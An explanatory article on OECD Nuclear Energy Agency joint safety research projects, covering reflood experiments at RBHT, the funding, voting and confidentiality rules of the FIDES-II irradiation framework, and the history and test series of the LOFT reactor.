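# Internationally shared nuclear safety test facilities and the joint projects of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency

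## What are nuclear safety test facilities for, and why do countries share them?

At a nuclear safety test facility, engineers reproduce part of a reactor accident, usually at reduced scale, and measure what happens. Many of these facilities are loops of pipework with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A few are research reactors in which operators push fuel rods past their normal limits. Regulators need the measurements to judge how far they can trust the calculations behind a power plant's licence.

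Since 1958, countries have shared the cost of many of these experiments, mostly through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a semi-autonomous body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They usually do so through a joint project, a time-limited research programme paid for by the organisations that sign its agreement. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* reports that members have completed close to 60 of these projects in reactor safety.

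### How a reactor loses its coolant

Water cools most of the world's power reactors. The fuel rods are long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, filled with uranium oxide pellets. Pumps drive water up between the rods, and the water carries away heat to make steam for a turbine. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because fission products, the radioactive elements that form when uranium splits, go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay produces roughly six or seven per cent of the reactor's full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, so the fuel rods still need water to cool them.

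A loss-of-coolant accident starts when a break lets that water escape from the reactor circuit. The pressure drops, the remaining water boils, and the rods dry out and heat up until an emergency system pumps fresh water in. The NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012) describes how regulators wrote a design rule for this accident in the 1970s. They judged a failure of the pressure vessel not credible, but required designers to assume that a main coolant pipe breaks completely and spills water from both ends. The core must stay coolable even then, and the rule limits the cladding's temperature and the amount of zirconium that may oxidise, because hot zirconium reacts with steam and turns brittle. If the emergency water fails to arrive, the event can become a severe accident, in which the core suffers heavy damage or melts and fission products such as iodine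 and caesium may escape.

To answer these questions, regulators rely on computer codes, programs that calculate how a reactor or its fuel behaves, and use experiments to check the codes. Breaking a pipe in a working power plant instead would destroy an asset worth billions and might contaminate the land around it. It would also show the result of only one break in one design under one set of conditions, and the outcome depends on the size and position of the break, the state of the pumps and the age of the fuel.

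### From experiment to licence

Engineers build a scaled model of part of a reactor, run an accident in it and record temperatures, pressures and flows. Analysts simulate the same accident with a computer code and compare the results with the measurements, a step called validation. If the difference is larger than the measurement uncertainty, the code's owners look for the faulty equation, revise it and test the code again on other data. A plant operator then uses the code in a licence application to show that the fuel cladding would stay below its temperature limit, and the regulator decides whether to accept the result.

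Early codes used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Operators later wanted realistic calculations, partly so that they could raise the power of existing plants. A realistic calculation is only usable if someone can state how wrong it might be, so good experiments became more valuable.

The Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) project carried out the first steps of the cycle. It studied reflood, the stage at which emergency water rises from below into a hot, dry core. The water boils so hard that steam carries droplets up from its surface, and these cool the dry rods above while the wetted zone slowly rises. Hochreiter, Cheung and colleagues (2010) originally planned the facility, at Pennsylvania State University, to improve realistic codes for this part of a large-break accident. Lin, Spring and colleagues describe a full-length test section with a seven-by-seven array of rods 3.66 metres tall.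 Electricity heats 45 of them, so the experiment involves no radioactive fuel.

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) served as operating agent, the member that runs the facility and carries out the experiments for the others. According to the NEA's *Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) Project Phase I Summary Report* (2025), twenty organisations from twelve countries joined, including regulators, research laboratories, the French utility EDF and the reactor vendor Framatome. The team ran sixteen experiments. In the eleven open tests, participants saw the measurements and could adjust their models. In the five blind tests, they received only the starting conditions and had to submit predictions before seeing any results, so they could not tune their models to a known answer.

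Water entered the bundle at speeds from 0.5 to 15 centimetres per second. At the slowest speed, the rods took about 27 minutes to cool fully. Some tests used a pulsing flow, which delayed the cooling. The NEA's *Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) Project* page describes this kind of flow as more likely in a real accident.

Fourteen organisations submitted calculations for each series, with eight codes between them. One of their checks was simple bookkeeping. By the time the wetted zone reaches the level where the rods produce most heat, all the injected water has either stayed in the bundle (M), left as steam (S) or left as liquid droplets (C, the "carryover"). As fractions of the water injected, these must satisfy

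M + S + C = 1

Most codes put C too high and M and S too low. The likely cause is the part of the code that calculates how much water the steam tears loose. A separate study, *Numerical Codes Validation of Liquid Droplet Entrainment during Reflood via NRC/PSU RBHT*, found the same fault in two codes using tests from the same facility, and warned that it could bias predictions of the peak cladding temperature.

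That temperature matters most for licensing because regulators limit it to 1,204°C. In one slow open test, every calculation with the NRC's code TRACE overestimated the measured peak, generally by more than 100 degrees. In a slow blind test, TRACE users again predicted too high a peak, while everyone who used another code, RELAP5, predicted one that was too low. In a fast blind test, TRACE users predicted that the hottest level would cool 100 to 300 seconds later than it did, while RELAP5 users predicted that it would cool about 100 seconds too early.

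An overestimate may force an operator to run a reactor at lower power than necessary. An underestimate is worse, because a plant could appear to meet the limit when it does not. Analysts are supposed to account for such errors by giving each prediction an uncertainty range, but in many cases the measured value fell outside the range, most consistently for carryover.

Experts who used the same code on the same test got significantly different answers. They had divided the heated length into anywhere from 15 to 84 segments and made their own choices about heat losses. The NEA calls the influence of such choices the "user effect", which means that validating a code partly tests the people who run it. It recommends that code developers write better guidelines.

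RBHT's first phase took the cycle as far as identifying the discrepancy. The codes' owners are responsible for correcting them, and national regulators make the licensing decisions. The NEA's *Analysing reflood thermal-hydraulics* reports that a second phase is due to run until 2026 and that 30 specialists met near Paris in June 2025 to compare its results.

### Loops, bundles and real fuel

RBHT is a separate-effects test. It isolates one process and measures it with many instruments so that analysts can find the equation at fault. Because it cannot show how a whole plant responds, engineers also use integral test facilities, which are scaled models of the complete cooling system, with vessel, pipes, pumps and steam generators. The best-known examples in the NEA's projects are PKL in Germany, LSTF in Japan and ATLAS in Korea. An integral test can show, for instance, how steam generators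 that have lost part of their water affect the flow through the core. A small model does not reproduce every effect in proportion, so teams run the same accident in facilities of different scale, which they call a counterpart test.

Tests with electric heaters also leave out the fuel itself. After years in a reactor, the pellets crack, gas builds up inside the rod and the cladding weakens. To see how such a rod fails, researchers put it in a research reactor, such as Cabri in France or TREAT in Idaho, and subject it to a power surge or a loss of cooling. For tests that need no chain reaction, they can use a hot cell, a shielded room where staff handle used fuel by remote control. The Studsvik laboratory in Sweden has run loss-of-coolant tests this way. According to the NEA's (2024) summary of a week of talks on joint projects, a new fuel usually goes through basic measurements, tests outside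 a reactor, tests inside a research reactor under normal and then abnormal conditions, and finally a trial of a few rods in a commercial plant.

In-reactor tests are the scarcest because few suitable research reactors remain. Most of these reactors are old, and they are expensive to run. NEA members share several of them under a framework called FIDES-II, which held its technical and board meetings in Idaho in autumn 2025 (*OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments*, Nuclear News, 2025).

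### Who organises the work

The NEA, which dates from February 1958 and has 34 member countries (Russia is suspended), organises joint projects but owns no test reactor. The facilities belong to national laboratories, universities and companies, and the host country usually pays the largest share of the cost. NEA staff provide the secretariat and standard agreements, and the agency's Data Bank stores the results. The members of each project set its fees and voting rules in the agreement they sign.

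Many projects start in the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), the NEA committee that reviews what is known about reactor safety and what still needs to be learned. It brings together regulators, researchers and technical support organisations, the expert bodies that do research and analysis for regulators. GRS does this work in Germany. IRSN did it in France until January 2025, when a new authority, ASNR, replaced it.

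Jean-Christophe Niel, then head of IRSN, described how a project usually proceeds in slides that the NEA (2023) published. A working group or a member raises a safety issue, the CSNI encourages work on it, and the interested parties decide whether to go ahead. One of them then leads the project as operating agent, and a summary of the results goes back to the CSNI for approval. The committee can encourage a project, but the interested organisations have to fund it.

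### Why countries share, and who pays less than they gain

In the 1960s governments pooled money for large reactor programmes that national industries later took over. Safety research, by contrast, became harder to fund nationally after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident turned attention from a single large pipe break to small breaks, which involve many more physical processes, and the research needed exceeded national budgets. By the early 1980s, according to the NEA, countries found it hard to continue their safety programmes without outside support. The United States proposed the first NEA project devoted entirely to safety research, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), and ten countries launched it in 1983.

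The economics have changed little since. Most of the cost of a test facility is fixed, because the building, instruments and crew cost about the same whether one country uses the data or twelve do. The crew is also hard to replace, since few people know how to run such an experiment and they leave once it stops. The results don't lose value with use or age. A droplet measurement from Pennsylvania helps a Korean analyst as much as an American one, and regulators who work from the same data have less to disagree about.

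Sharing can make each country's cost quite small. In 2011 the NEA listed a three-year project on the behaviour of iodine with ten member countries and a budget of €0.9 million, which would be €30,000 per country a year if split evenly. Even the largest members feel pressure to share costs. The NEA's slides quote Raymond Furstenau, who directed research at the NRC, as telling the agency's January 2023 meeting that "we cannot afford to go it alone".

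But a result that helps everyone also helps those who paid nothing, which economists call the free-rider problem. Project results generally become available, on request, to professionals in NEA member countries three years after a project ends, so a government in no hurry can wait. By waiting, it gives up the chance to choose the tests, send staff to the facility and use the data early. Those losses matter to a regulator with a licence application to review, but they may not matter to others.

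Some evidence suggests that the costs have become unevenly shared. The NEA reported in 2024 that some government organisations fund most of its safety projects, and that they doubt they can join more if the total cost rises. This is consistent with free riding, though a few countries also own a large share of the world's reactors and would pay more under any fair scheme. The problem is probably worst for upkeep. A joint project pays for a set of experiments, and maintaining the facility is not its primary mission, so the host may have to pay the fixed costs alone between projects.

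Companies join shared projects more readily when a technology is far from the market, and become reluctant to exchange data once they are close to selling it. Several facilities that developers built for new reactor designs are closed to joint research.

### The main projects

*Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow* (Magwood, 2026) reports that the NEA had 30 major joint projects in January 2026, including shared databases and projects on radioactive waste and radiological protection. The NEA lists 19 safety projects as current, but the mandates of seven ended in 2025. The other 12 have mandates that run into 2026 or beyond. The table shows a selection, with successive phases of a project in one row.

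| Project | Years | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Reactor Project | 1958–, mandate to 2026 | Norway | Fuel and materials (reactor closed in 2018) |
| Dragon | 1959–1976 | United Kingdom | High-temperature gas-cooled reactor |
| LOFT | 1983–1989 | United States | Loss-of-coolant accidents in a small reactor |
| TMI-2 Vessel Investigation | 1988–1993 | United States | Damaged vessel from Three Mile Island |
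| RASPLAV and MASCA | 1994–2007 | Russia | Molten core material inside the vessel |
| Cabri International Project | 2000–, mandate to 2026 | France | Fuel rods in sudden power surges |
| PKL and ETHARINUS | 2004–2024 | Germany | Integral cooling tests |
| SCIP | 2004–, mandate to 2029 | Sweden | Strength of used fuel cladding |
| ROSA | 2005–2012 | Japan | Integral cooling tests |
| LOFC | 2011–, mandate to 2027 | Japan | Gas-cooled reactor without forced cooling |
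| BSAF to FACE | 2012–2025 | Japan | Fukushima Daiichi accident |
| ATLAS | 2014–2024 | Korea | Integral cooling tests |
| RBHT | 2019–2022; second phase 2023–2026 | United States | Reflood |
| FIDES-II | 2021–, mandate to 2027 | Several countries | In-reactor tests of fuel and materials |

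## How is an NEA joint project paid for, governed and kept confidential?

The Czech government's register of contracts holds the full legal text of FIDES-II, the NEA's framework for in-reactor tests, including what each member pays. The *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* has twelve articles and a set of appendices, and is a good example of how members run a joint project. Some of its rules are unusual, though, because FIDES-II covers many experiments in several reactors, while most joint projects use a single facility.

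The members, or "parties", are organisations, not states. The original list has 28, from 14 countries and the European Commission. The agreement took effect on 3 October 2022. The parties budget in three-year terms, and in March 2024 extended the agreement for a second term, which ends on 31 March 2027.

### Joining, and proposing an experiment

Before an organisation can join, the government of the NEA member country where it has its headquarters must designate it in writing. The organisation then applies to the Governing Board, where each party has one seat. Every board member must approve the application in writing, so any party can block it. The same procedure applies when one organisation replaces another, as can happen when a government reorganises its agencies. France's IRSN, for example, signed the agreement and has since been replaced by ASNR.

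Designation gives governments some control over which of their companies and laboratories exchange reactor data abroad. Export controls can further limit who takes part, and in 2024 the NEA advised members to discuss them while still planning a project. Some joint projects have admitted organisations from countries outside the NEA.

The board meets at least once a year. It sets priorities, chooses experiments and divides the money between them. A Technical Advisory Group of experts named by the parties reviews the proposals, but it can only make recommendations. For the term that starts in April 2027, the advisory group ranked the proposals and members turned the ranking into several possible programmes. The board chose between them at a meeting in Mol, Belgium, in April 2026 (NEA, 2026).

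Each experiment series is called a JEEP (Joint ExpErimental Programme). A core group of one or more parties proposes the series and contributes money or help in kind, such as reactor time or used fuel. If the group has more than one member, the members sign a separate agreement on how to split the costs, who owns the nuclear material and who disposes of the waste. The operating agent must belong to the core group.

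SCK CEN, CEA and EDF proposed P2M, a series of tests on fuel under a slow rise in power. SCK CEN, the Belgian research centre, runs the tests in its BR2 reactor, and CEA, France's atomic energy commission, makes and examines the fuel rods. In April 2023, at the core group's suggestion, the advisory group recommended reassessing the series after the early tests, and the board agreed. Since the board can end a JEEP, such a review gives the other parties a chance to stop paying for a test that is going badly. But an operating agent also sits on the board that approves its budget, and the agreement does not require it to abstain.

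NEA staff act as secretariat to both bodies and as treasurer, but the NEA is not a party and has no vote. The staff invoice the parties once the board approves, hold the money in accounts under OECD financial rules and report on the spending. Parties can take disputes between them to the agency's Director-General.

### Who pays

The fees for the second term, from 2024 to 2027, add up to €13,587,635. Sorting the 28 parties by type gives this picture.

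| Type of party | Members | Fees (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | US NRC, Japan's NRA | 3.09 | 22.7% |
| Regulator and research institute with a joint fee | Switzerland's ENSI and Paul Scherrer Institute | 0.62 | 4.6% |
| Technical support organisations | GRS (Germany), IRSN (France) | 0.99 | 7.3% |
| Government departments | US Department of Energy, Finland's economy ministry | 1.18 | 8.7% |
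| Research centres | Eleven, including SCK CEN, CEA and the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory | 3.04 | 22.4% |
| Utilities and the electricity industry's research institutes | EDF, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, CRIEPI (Japan), EPRI (United States) | 3.31 | 24.4% |
| Fuel and reactor suppliers | Framatome, Westinghouse Sweden, KEPCO Nuclear Fuel, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, ALVEL | 1.36 | 10.0% |

Regulators pay only about a quarter of the fees. The NRC is the largest single contributor, at €2.0 million or 14.8 per cent, but the utilities and their research institutes pay more than the NRC and Japan's NRA combined. Industry as a whole pays 34 per cent. These shares are consistent with the NEA's 2024 statement that government organisations fund most of its safety projects, because much of the public money comes from laboratories and ministries, and EDF is also state-owned.

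The agreement gives no formula for the fees, and they vary widely. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute pays €35,000 for three years, less than a fiftieth of what the NRC pays. Some countries split their fee between several organisations. Japan's €2.3 million, for example, comes from its regulator, two research bodies and a manufacturer. The NEA has suggested recruiting more companies to share the amount allocated to their country.

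Total fees rose by 0.5 per cent between the first term and the second, which is a cut after inflation. Seven fees rose by 10 per cent, eighteen stayed the same and one, paid by the Spanish research centre CIEMAT, fell by half. Over the same period the programme grew from four JEEPs to nine. About €2.5 million left over from the first term helps to pay for the larger programme.

The NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* puts member fees at €13 million for 2024 to 2027 and the value of the work at about €30 million. Even with the leftover money, the common fund would cover only a little over half of that. Most of the rest probably comes from the core groups, whose contributions the fee table leaves out. The parties with the strongest interest in an experiment pay extra for it, and the others get access to the results for their ordinary fee.

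The NEA's charge was €990,000 in the first term and is €1,050,000 in the second, or €350,000 a year. Over both terms, this comes to 7.5 per cent of the €27.1 million budget, with another €171,000 set aside for meetings and the secretariat's travel. Parties pay for their own staff time and travel on top of their fees. The NEA's share looks reasonable for a programme with nine experiment series, but a small project could not afford a secretariat of this size, which costs more for one term than the entire budget of the iodine project that the NEA listed in 2011.

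### How the money votes

The board first tries to reach consensus, which means that no representative objects before the deadline. If someone does object, parties that contribute at least two thirds of the funds can still approve the decision. With F for the total funds and A for the contributions of the parties in favour, a decision passes if

A ≥ (2/3) × F

Parties that pay more than a third can therefore block a proposal. A party that does not reply helps a proposal pass at the consensus stage, but at the voting stage its silence has the same effect as a refusal.

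The three largest contributors come very close to the blocking threshold.

| | Second term (€) | Both terms (€) |
|---|---|---|
| US NRC | 2,012,535 | 3,842,112 |
| EDF | 1,450,000 | 2,900,000 |
| Japan's NRA | 1,077,965 | 2,155,930 |
| Three together | 4,540,500 | 8,898,042 |
| One third of all fees | 4,529,212 | 9,034,504 |
| Share of the three | 33.4% | 32.8% |

The three could block a decision with about €11,000 to spare if only the second term's fees count, but they would fall about €136,000 short if the fees for both terms count. It is unclear which total applies. The agreement defines the funds as all the money that the parties have "provided" under it, which suggests a running total, but "provided" could mean either money already paid or money promised. The parties would have to settle these questions before they could decide a close vote.

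Other coalitions also reach the threshold on either count. Any two of the United States, France and Japan can block a decision if each country's organisations vote together. The industry members, with just over 34 per cent, can also do so if they are united. So can the regulators and their support organisations, who hold about the same share if the joint Swiss fee counts as theirs. Members do not have to vote in these groups, but they can work out before a vote which groups could block a decision.

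Only financial contributions count in these votes, which puts the reactor owners at a disadvantage. SCK CEN makes BR2 available but has 2.9 per cent of the votes. It can have more influence within its own JEEP. The board may set up a separate advisory group for a series, where a contested decision needs the support of members who provide at least 75 per cent of that series' budget, including in-kind contributions.

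Some decisions, including admitting members and changing the framework's purpose or fees, need every party's approval. The Korean institute, which pays €35,000, has the same power over these decisions as the NRC. This makes joining safer for a small organisation, because the large payers cannot raise its fee without its consent. The need for unanimous approval also helps explain why the fees have hardly changed.

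### Who owns the results, and when others see them

The core group owns the results of its JEEP, and all parties jointly own whatever else the framework produces. The other parties may use the JEEP's results, but "exclusively for internal research and development purposes". This may not cover a regulator who wants to rely on a measurement in a licensing decision, especially if the regulator must publish its reasons. A regulator who expects to use the data this way has a good reason to join the core group, as the NRC did for HERA, a JEEP on sudden power surges.

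During a non-disclosure period, parties need the board's written approval to pass results to outsiders other than a list of named organisations. They also need approval to publish a paper or give a conference talk. The board can set the length of the period. Otherwise, it ends in October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect. Once the period ends, organisations in NEA member countries can request the data.

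The nine years are closer in practice to the three that the NEA describes as typical than they sound, because those three run from the end of a project. If FIDES-II ended in March 2027, the usual rule would release its data in March 2030, about a year and a half before the default date. Under the default rule, data from early experiments stay confidential longest, about eight years for a test from 2023. The rule does not protect results from the latest experiments. One series will irradiate cladding samples in the Czech power plant at Temelín, and its team expects to be examining them until 2032, so the board would have to set a later date to keep those results confidential.

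Secrecy makes free riding less attractive, especially for a fuel maker whose competitors would have the data years earlier. It also makes companies willing to lend samples and designs they would otherwise withhold. The agreement protects these if the owner marks them as confidential or, after mentioning them in a meeting, confirms in writing within five days that they are confidential.

Confidentiality disadvantages everyone outside the project. An independent scientist who doubts a conclusion may have to wait years for the measurements behind it, and by then a regulator may already have approved the fuel. Even when the data are released, they do not go to the general public, or to China and India, which run large nuclear programmes but are not NEA members. Because publication is an ordinary board decision, the industry members could together block the early release of an unwelcome result.

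There is more scrutiny within the group, where regulators see the same data as the companies they regulate and competing suppliers can check each other's interpretations. This is probably enough to catch most technical errors, but it does less to reassure someone who distrusts the nuclear sector as a whole, since everyone with early access belongs to the sector or regulates it.

### Leaving

A party can leave with six months' notice, and the agreement sets no exit fee. It must also leave all its JEEPs, unless the board unanimously decides otherwise. It normally keeps access to the results produced up to its withdrawal and must keep protecting them. If a party breaks its obligations, for instance by not paying, the chair can send a formal notice. A party that has not fixed the breach within 60 days counts as having withdrawn.

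All activities depend on "the availability of appropriated funds", and a party that loses its funding and cannot find a substitute must withdraw. The text states that it "does not constitute an international agreement", so it does not bind governments as a treaty would. French law applies unless the disputing parties agree otherwise, and an arbitrator in Paris can settle a dispute only if both sides consent in writing.

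These terms make the agreement easy to sign, and without them FIDES-II would almost certainly have fewer members. A public agency whose parliament votes its budget each year cannot safely promise money for a decade. A company would hesitate to accept open-ended liability for a reactor that someone else operates, but under the agreement each party is responsible only for its own work.

The operating agents bear the risk of a member withdrawing, because they have to hire staff, build test rigs and reserve reactor time years ahead. One of the two Temelín assemblies, for example, is to stay in the reactor for about 30 months, five times the notice period. If the NRC left, the framework would lose about a seventh of its fees. The second term's emergency reserve is €200,000, a tenth of what the NRC pays. A departing member loses future results and its say in the programme, which probably deters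 withdrawal more than anything in the legal text. But this loss can't prevent a withdrawal forced by a government budget cut.

The framework must also be renewed regularly. The parties have already used the one extension the board could grant, and continuing under the same agreement after March 2027 requires every party's written approval.

### Changes in NEA membership

Only governments of NEA member countries can designate new parties, so the agency's membership affects who can take part. The largest recent change was the suspension of Russia, which had joined in 2013. The OECD's ruling body suspended Russia's membership on 11 April 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with effect from 11 May, as Interfax reported in *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022).

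Russia seems to have kept paying its dues for some time afterwards. The government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Россия не будет платить взнос в бюджет атомного агентства ОЭСР в этом году* (2026) that Russia had paid annually until it refused in 2025, and that it would not pay in 2026 either. The state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Россия отказалась платить взнос в бюджет ОЭСР в этом году* (2026) that the nuclear corporation Rosatom had proposed withholding the 61.3 million roubles. The government redirected the money to cleaning up land in Tajikistan that uranium mining had damaged.

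The loss of Russian facilities matters more for joint projects than the dues. The NEA reported in 2024 that its members had lost access to the MIR research reactor and to PSB-VVER, a test loop that had its own joint project from 2003 to 2008. PSB-VVER models the Russian-designed VVER reactors, which also run in Finland, Hungary, Czechia and several other member countries. These countries still need data on their plants and now have fewer facilities that can provide it.

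An American departure would do more damage to FIDES-II, because the three US parties pay 23 per cent of its fees. The possibility came up in January 2026, when the US president issued a memorandum on leaving bodies that he considered contrary to American interests (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The NEA's *Member countries* still listed the United States in July 2026. Members from 14 countries and the European Commission, as many as on the original list, attended the FIDES-II meeting in April and discussed new results from the American reactor TREAT. Slides by the NEA (2026) also list the United States as a co-host of the agency's next ministerial meeting on building new reactors.

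American funding is harder to judge because the fee table shows only what was promised in 2024, not what has been paid since. The NRC and the Department of Energy each agreed to pay 10 per cent more in the second term than in the first, but both promises depend on later budgets.

Ukraine may become the next member. In October 2026 the NEA's Steering Committee backed the start of its accession, according to LB.ua's *Керівний комітет Агентства з ядерної енергії ОЕСР підтримав запуск процесу приєднання України* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine is beginning the process of joining the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency* quotes the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that the agency will next send a mission to assess the country's nuclear sector and legal framework. Member states would then decide whether to admit Ukraine. As a member, Ukraine could designate its own organisations for FIDES-II, but every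 existing party would have to approve them.

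## How did the LOFT reactor pass from an American to an international programme?

American engineers had staged accidents in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), a small pressurised water reactor in Idaho, since 1976. By early 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) no longer wanted to pay for it, but the members of the NEA's first joint project devoted entirely to safety research wanted to keep it running. The project's board met in Paris that February. Each member had one seat, and a separate group of experts advised on the tests, much as in FIDES-II today.

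LOFT could produce 50 megawatts of heat and was about one-fiftieth the size of a commercial plant. The NEA's *CSNI0013 LOFT/LP-FP-2* (1989) describes it as the only integral test facility with a nuclear core. Two LOFT engineers, Reeder and Berta, explain in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility* that they scaled it by volume, reducing the coolant roughly in proportion to the power. As a result, an accident unfolded at about the same speed as in a full-size plant. The fuel rods had the normal diameter but only half the normal length.

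The reactor had two coolant loops. One worked like the loop of a power plant, with pumps and a steam generator. The other simulated a pipe break with fast-opening valves that emptied the circuit into a tank. Staff could also replace the central fuel assembly with one that had special rods and instruments.

### From one meltdown to a series of tests

The US Atomic Energy Commission planned LOFT in 1962 for a single nuclear experiment. Operators would break a main coolant pipe, provide no emergency cooling, let the core melt and see whether the containment building held the fission products. Construction began in October 1964. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the contractor had to redesign the core a year later because commercial reactors were switching from stainless steel to zirconium alloy cladding.

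By then the planned meltdown was becoming less useful. Commercial reactors grew to about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and designers added emergency cooling systems meant to keep the core from melting. Regulators needed to know whether these systems worked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes tests in 1970 and 1971 at Semiscale, a small rig with electric heaters, in which steam pressure unexpectedly held back the emergency water. Public hearings on emergency cooling followed in 1972 and 1973. The Commission then had LOFT modified to provide data for checking computer codes and to look for unforeseen effects.

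The first test with nuclear heat took place in December 1978, sixteen years after the original plan. Critics had complained, Time magazine reported, that nobody had ever really tested an emergency core cooling system. In this test and the next, the cladding cooled sooner and stayed cooler than analysts had expected. The analysts took this as evidence that the licensing rules were cautious, although LOFT's core was also shorter than a power plant's and therefore easier to cool.

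After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC changed LOFT's focus again, to small breaks and to slow accidents in which operators have time to improve or worsen the outcome. By September 1982 LOFT had completed 36 experiments for the NRC.

### Who paid to keep LOFT open

LOFT cost about $50 million a year, and running fewer tests saved little. In July 1980 the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety recommended closing it after fiscal year 1982 unless the nuclear industry took it over. The committee expected little benefit from more short tests, and LOFT lost too much heat to represent long accidents well. A review group set up by the NRC supported a few more tests, into 1983. It gave little support to tests that would damage the fuel, partly because contamination would make the reactor more expensive to dismantle.

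Several countries already had engineers in Idaho under bilateral agreements with the NRC, and many used the data. *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project* (Fell and Modro, 1990) describes how the LOFT team toured these countries in early 1982 to seek support. The team found plenty of interest, but separate talks with each government produced no agreement on a single list of tests or on a body to run them. The US Department of Energy therefore turned to the NEA, whose specialists had been comparing cooling codes with experiments since 1973. The NEA's Steering Committee took up the proposal in April 1982, and by October enough countries had promised money for the project to go ahead.

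The new members most wanted the tests that the NRC's reviewers had advised against. Germany in particular wanted to measure how fission products escape from failing fuel. Such tests need real fuel, which gave foreign governments a reason to pay for a nuclear facility.

In July 1982 the United States suggested that other countries contribute $35 million to LOFT, but they offered much less. By October Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had each offered $5 million, Italy $2.5 million, Sweden and Finland $1 million together, Switzerland $0.7 million and Austria $0.3 million, a total of $19.5 million. France supported the continued use of LOFT but did not join. Spain joined in September 1984 with $0.75 million.

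The agreed budget was $91.21 million, including $21.51 million to decommission the reactor, though the executive summary of the official account (OECD LOFT Project, 1990) also gives the total as $91.25 million. If the foreign pledges did not change, the United States covered nearly four fifths of either total. Foreign money alone could not have saved LOFT, but it probably made the American share easier to justify in Washington.

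### The six tests of cooling

The Department of Energy served as operating agent and hired EG&G Idaho, the company that already ran the reactor.

| Test | Date | Simulated accident | Who led the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FW-1 | 20 February 1983 | Steam generators lose their water supply | United States |
| LP-SB-1 | 23 June 1983 | Small break, pumps stopped early | United States |
| LP-SB-2 | 14 July 1983 | Small break, pumps stopped late | United States |
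| LP-02-6 | 3 October 1983 | Complete break of a main pipe, US licensing case | United States |
| LP-LB-1 | 3 February 1984 | Complete break of a main pipe, UK licensing case | United Kingdom |
| LP-SB-3 | 5 March 1984 | Small break, high-pressure injection unavailable | Italy |
| LP-FP-1 | 19 December 1984 | Large break, late cooling, burst fuel rods | Germany |
| LP-FP-2 | 3 July 1985 | Leak through a failed valve, overheated fuel | United States |

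The first test took place ten days after the first board meeting, so the other members had little chance to influence it. EG&G had also largely fixed the next two, and the NRC alone set the conditions for LP-02-6. In practice, international control of the programme began with the fifth test.

In LP-FW-1 the steam generators could no longer carry heat away. Operators opened a relief valve to let hot coolant out and pumped cold water in, a procedure called feed and bleed. This kept the core cool for the two hours of the test. Calculations made after the test matched the pressure to within 2 per cent in the first minute, but the error later grew to as much as 20 per cent.

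Tests LP-SB-1 and LP-SB-2 examined when operators should stop the main pumps, a question that had mattered at Three Mile Island. Both simulated a three-inch hole in the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot water from the reactor vessel to the steam generator. In one test the pumps stopped after 24 seconds, and in the other they ran for almost 50 minutes. The core stayed covered both times, and the lowest water level was nearly the same, although calculations with the NRC's code RELAP5 had predicted that running the pumps that long would expel so much water that the core would dry out.

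The RELAP5 code was wrong because it kept steam and water mixed while the pumps ran, but in the real pipe the water sank and the steam collected above it. Once the water level had fallen below the hole, mostly steam escaped, and steam carries away much less mass. A later version of the code handled the first test better but still failed to predict when the water and steam would separate in the second. The result applies only to hot-leg breaks. Earlier NRC tests with a break in the cold leg, the return pipe, had shown that running the pumps longer does increase coolant loss.

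LP-02-6 and LP-LB-1 both simulated a complete break of a cold leg, but the peak cladding temperature was 840 kelvin (567°C) in LP-02-6 and 1,261 kelvin (988°C) in LP-LB-1. For LP-02-6, the NRC used the assumptions of its own licensing rules, and the pumps slowed gradually, pushing water up through the core. For LP-LB-1, the British wanted to reproduce what they expected in their planned Sizewell B plant, so they disconnected the pumps' flywheels to stop the flow quickly and provided less emergency water. Even so, the cladding stayed below the American limit of 1,204°C and did not rupture.

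American and British analysts also disagreed about the thermocouples attached to the outside of the rods. The Americans thought the readings were nearly correct, but the British concluded that the thermocouples had poor contact with the cladding and cooled sooner than it did. If the British were right, a code adjusted to fit the readings would overestimate how easily a core cools. The question was still open in 1990.

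Experiment LP-SB-3, an Italian proposal, combined a small cold-leg break with the loss of high-pressure injection. The core began to dry out after 70 minutes. When the cladding reached 977 kelvin (704°C), operators released steam from the steam generator and fed water into the generator. This lowered the reactor's pressure until its accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure, could empty into the circuit and cool the core. The computer codes predicted the sequence fairly well but overestimated how fast the dry fuel would heat up.

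### The two tests that damaged fuel

LP-FP-1 was supposed to burst 22 pressurised fuel rods and release the fission products that had collected between the pellets and the cladding. Emergency water would then arrive before the pellets overheated. On the first attempt, on 12 December 1984, operators stopped the test after 50 seconds because an indicator wrongly showed that a valve simulating the break had failed to open.

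A week later the team tried again, but staff had left a gas bubble in an emergency water line. As the reactor lost pressure, the bubble expanded and pushed a small amount of water into the top of the vessel too early. Only 8 of the 22 rods burst. The team had been so confident that all of them would burst that it had planned no examination of the fuel. It had to puncture the rods afterwards to count the intact ones, and the count was still uncertain by two. Some instruments also failed. Analysts could still work out how the escaped gases, iodine and caesium had divided between the reactor circuit and the tank, but the test conditions were not the ones planned.

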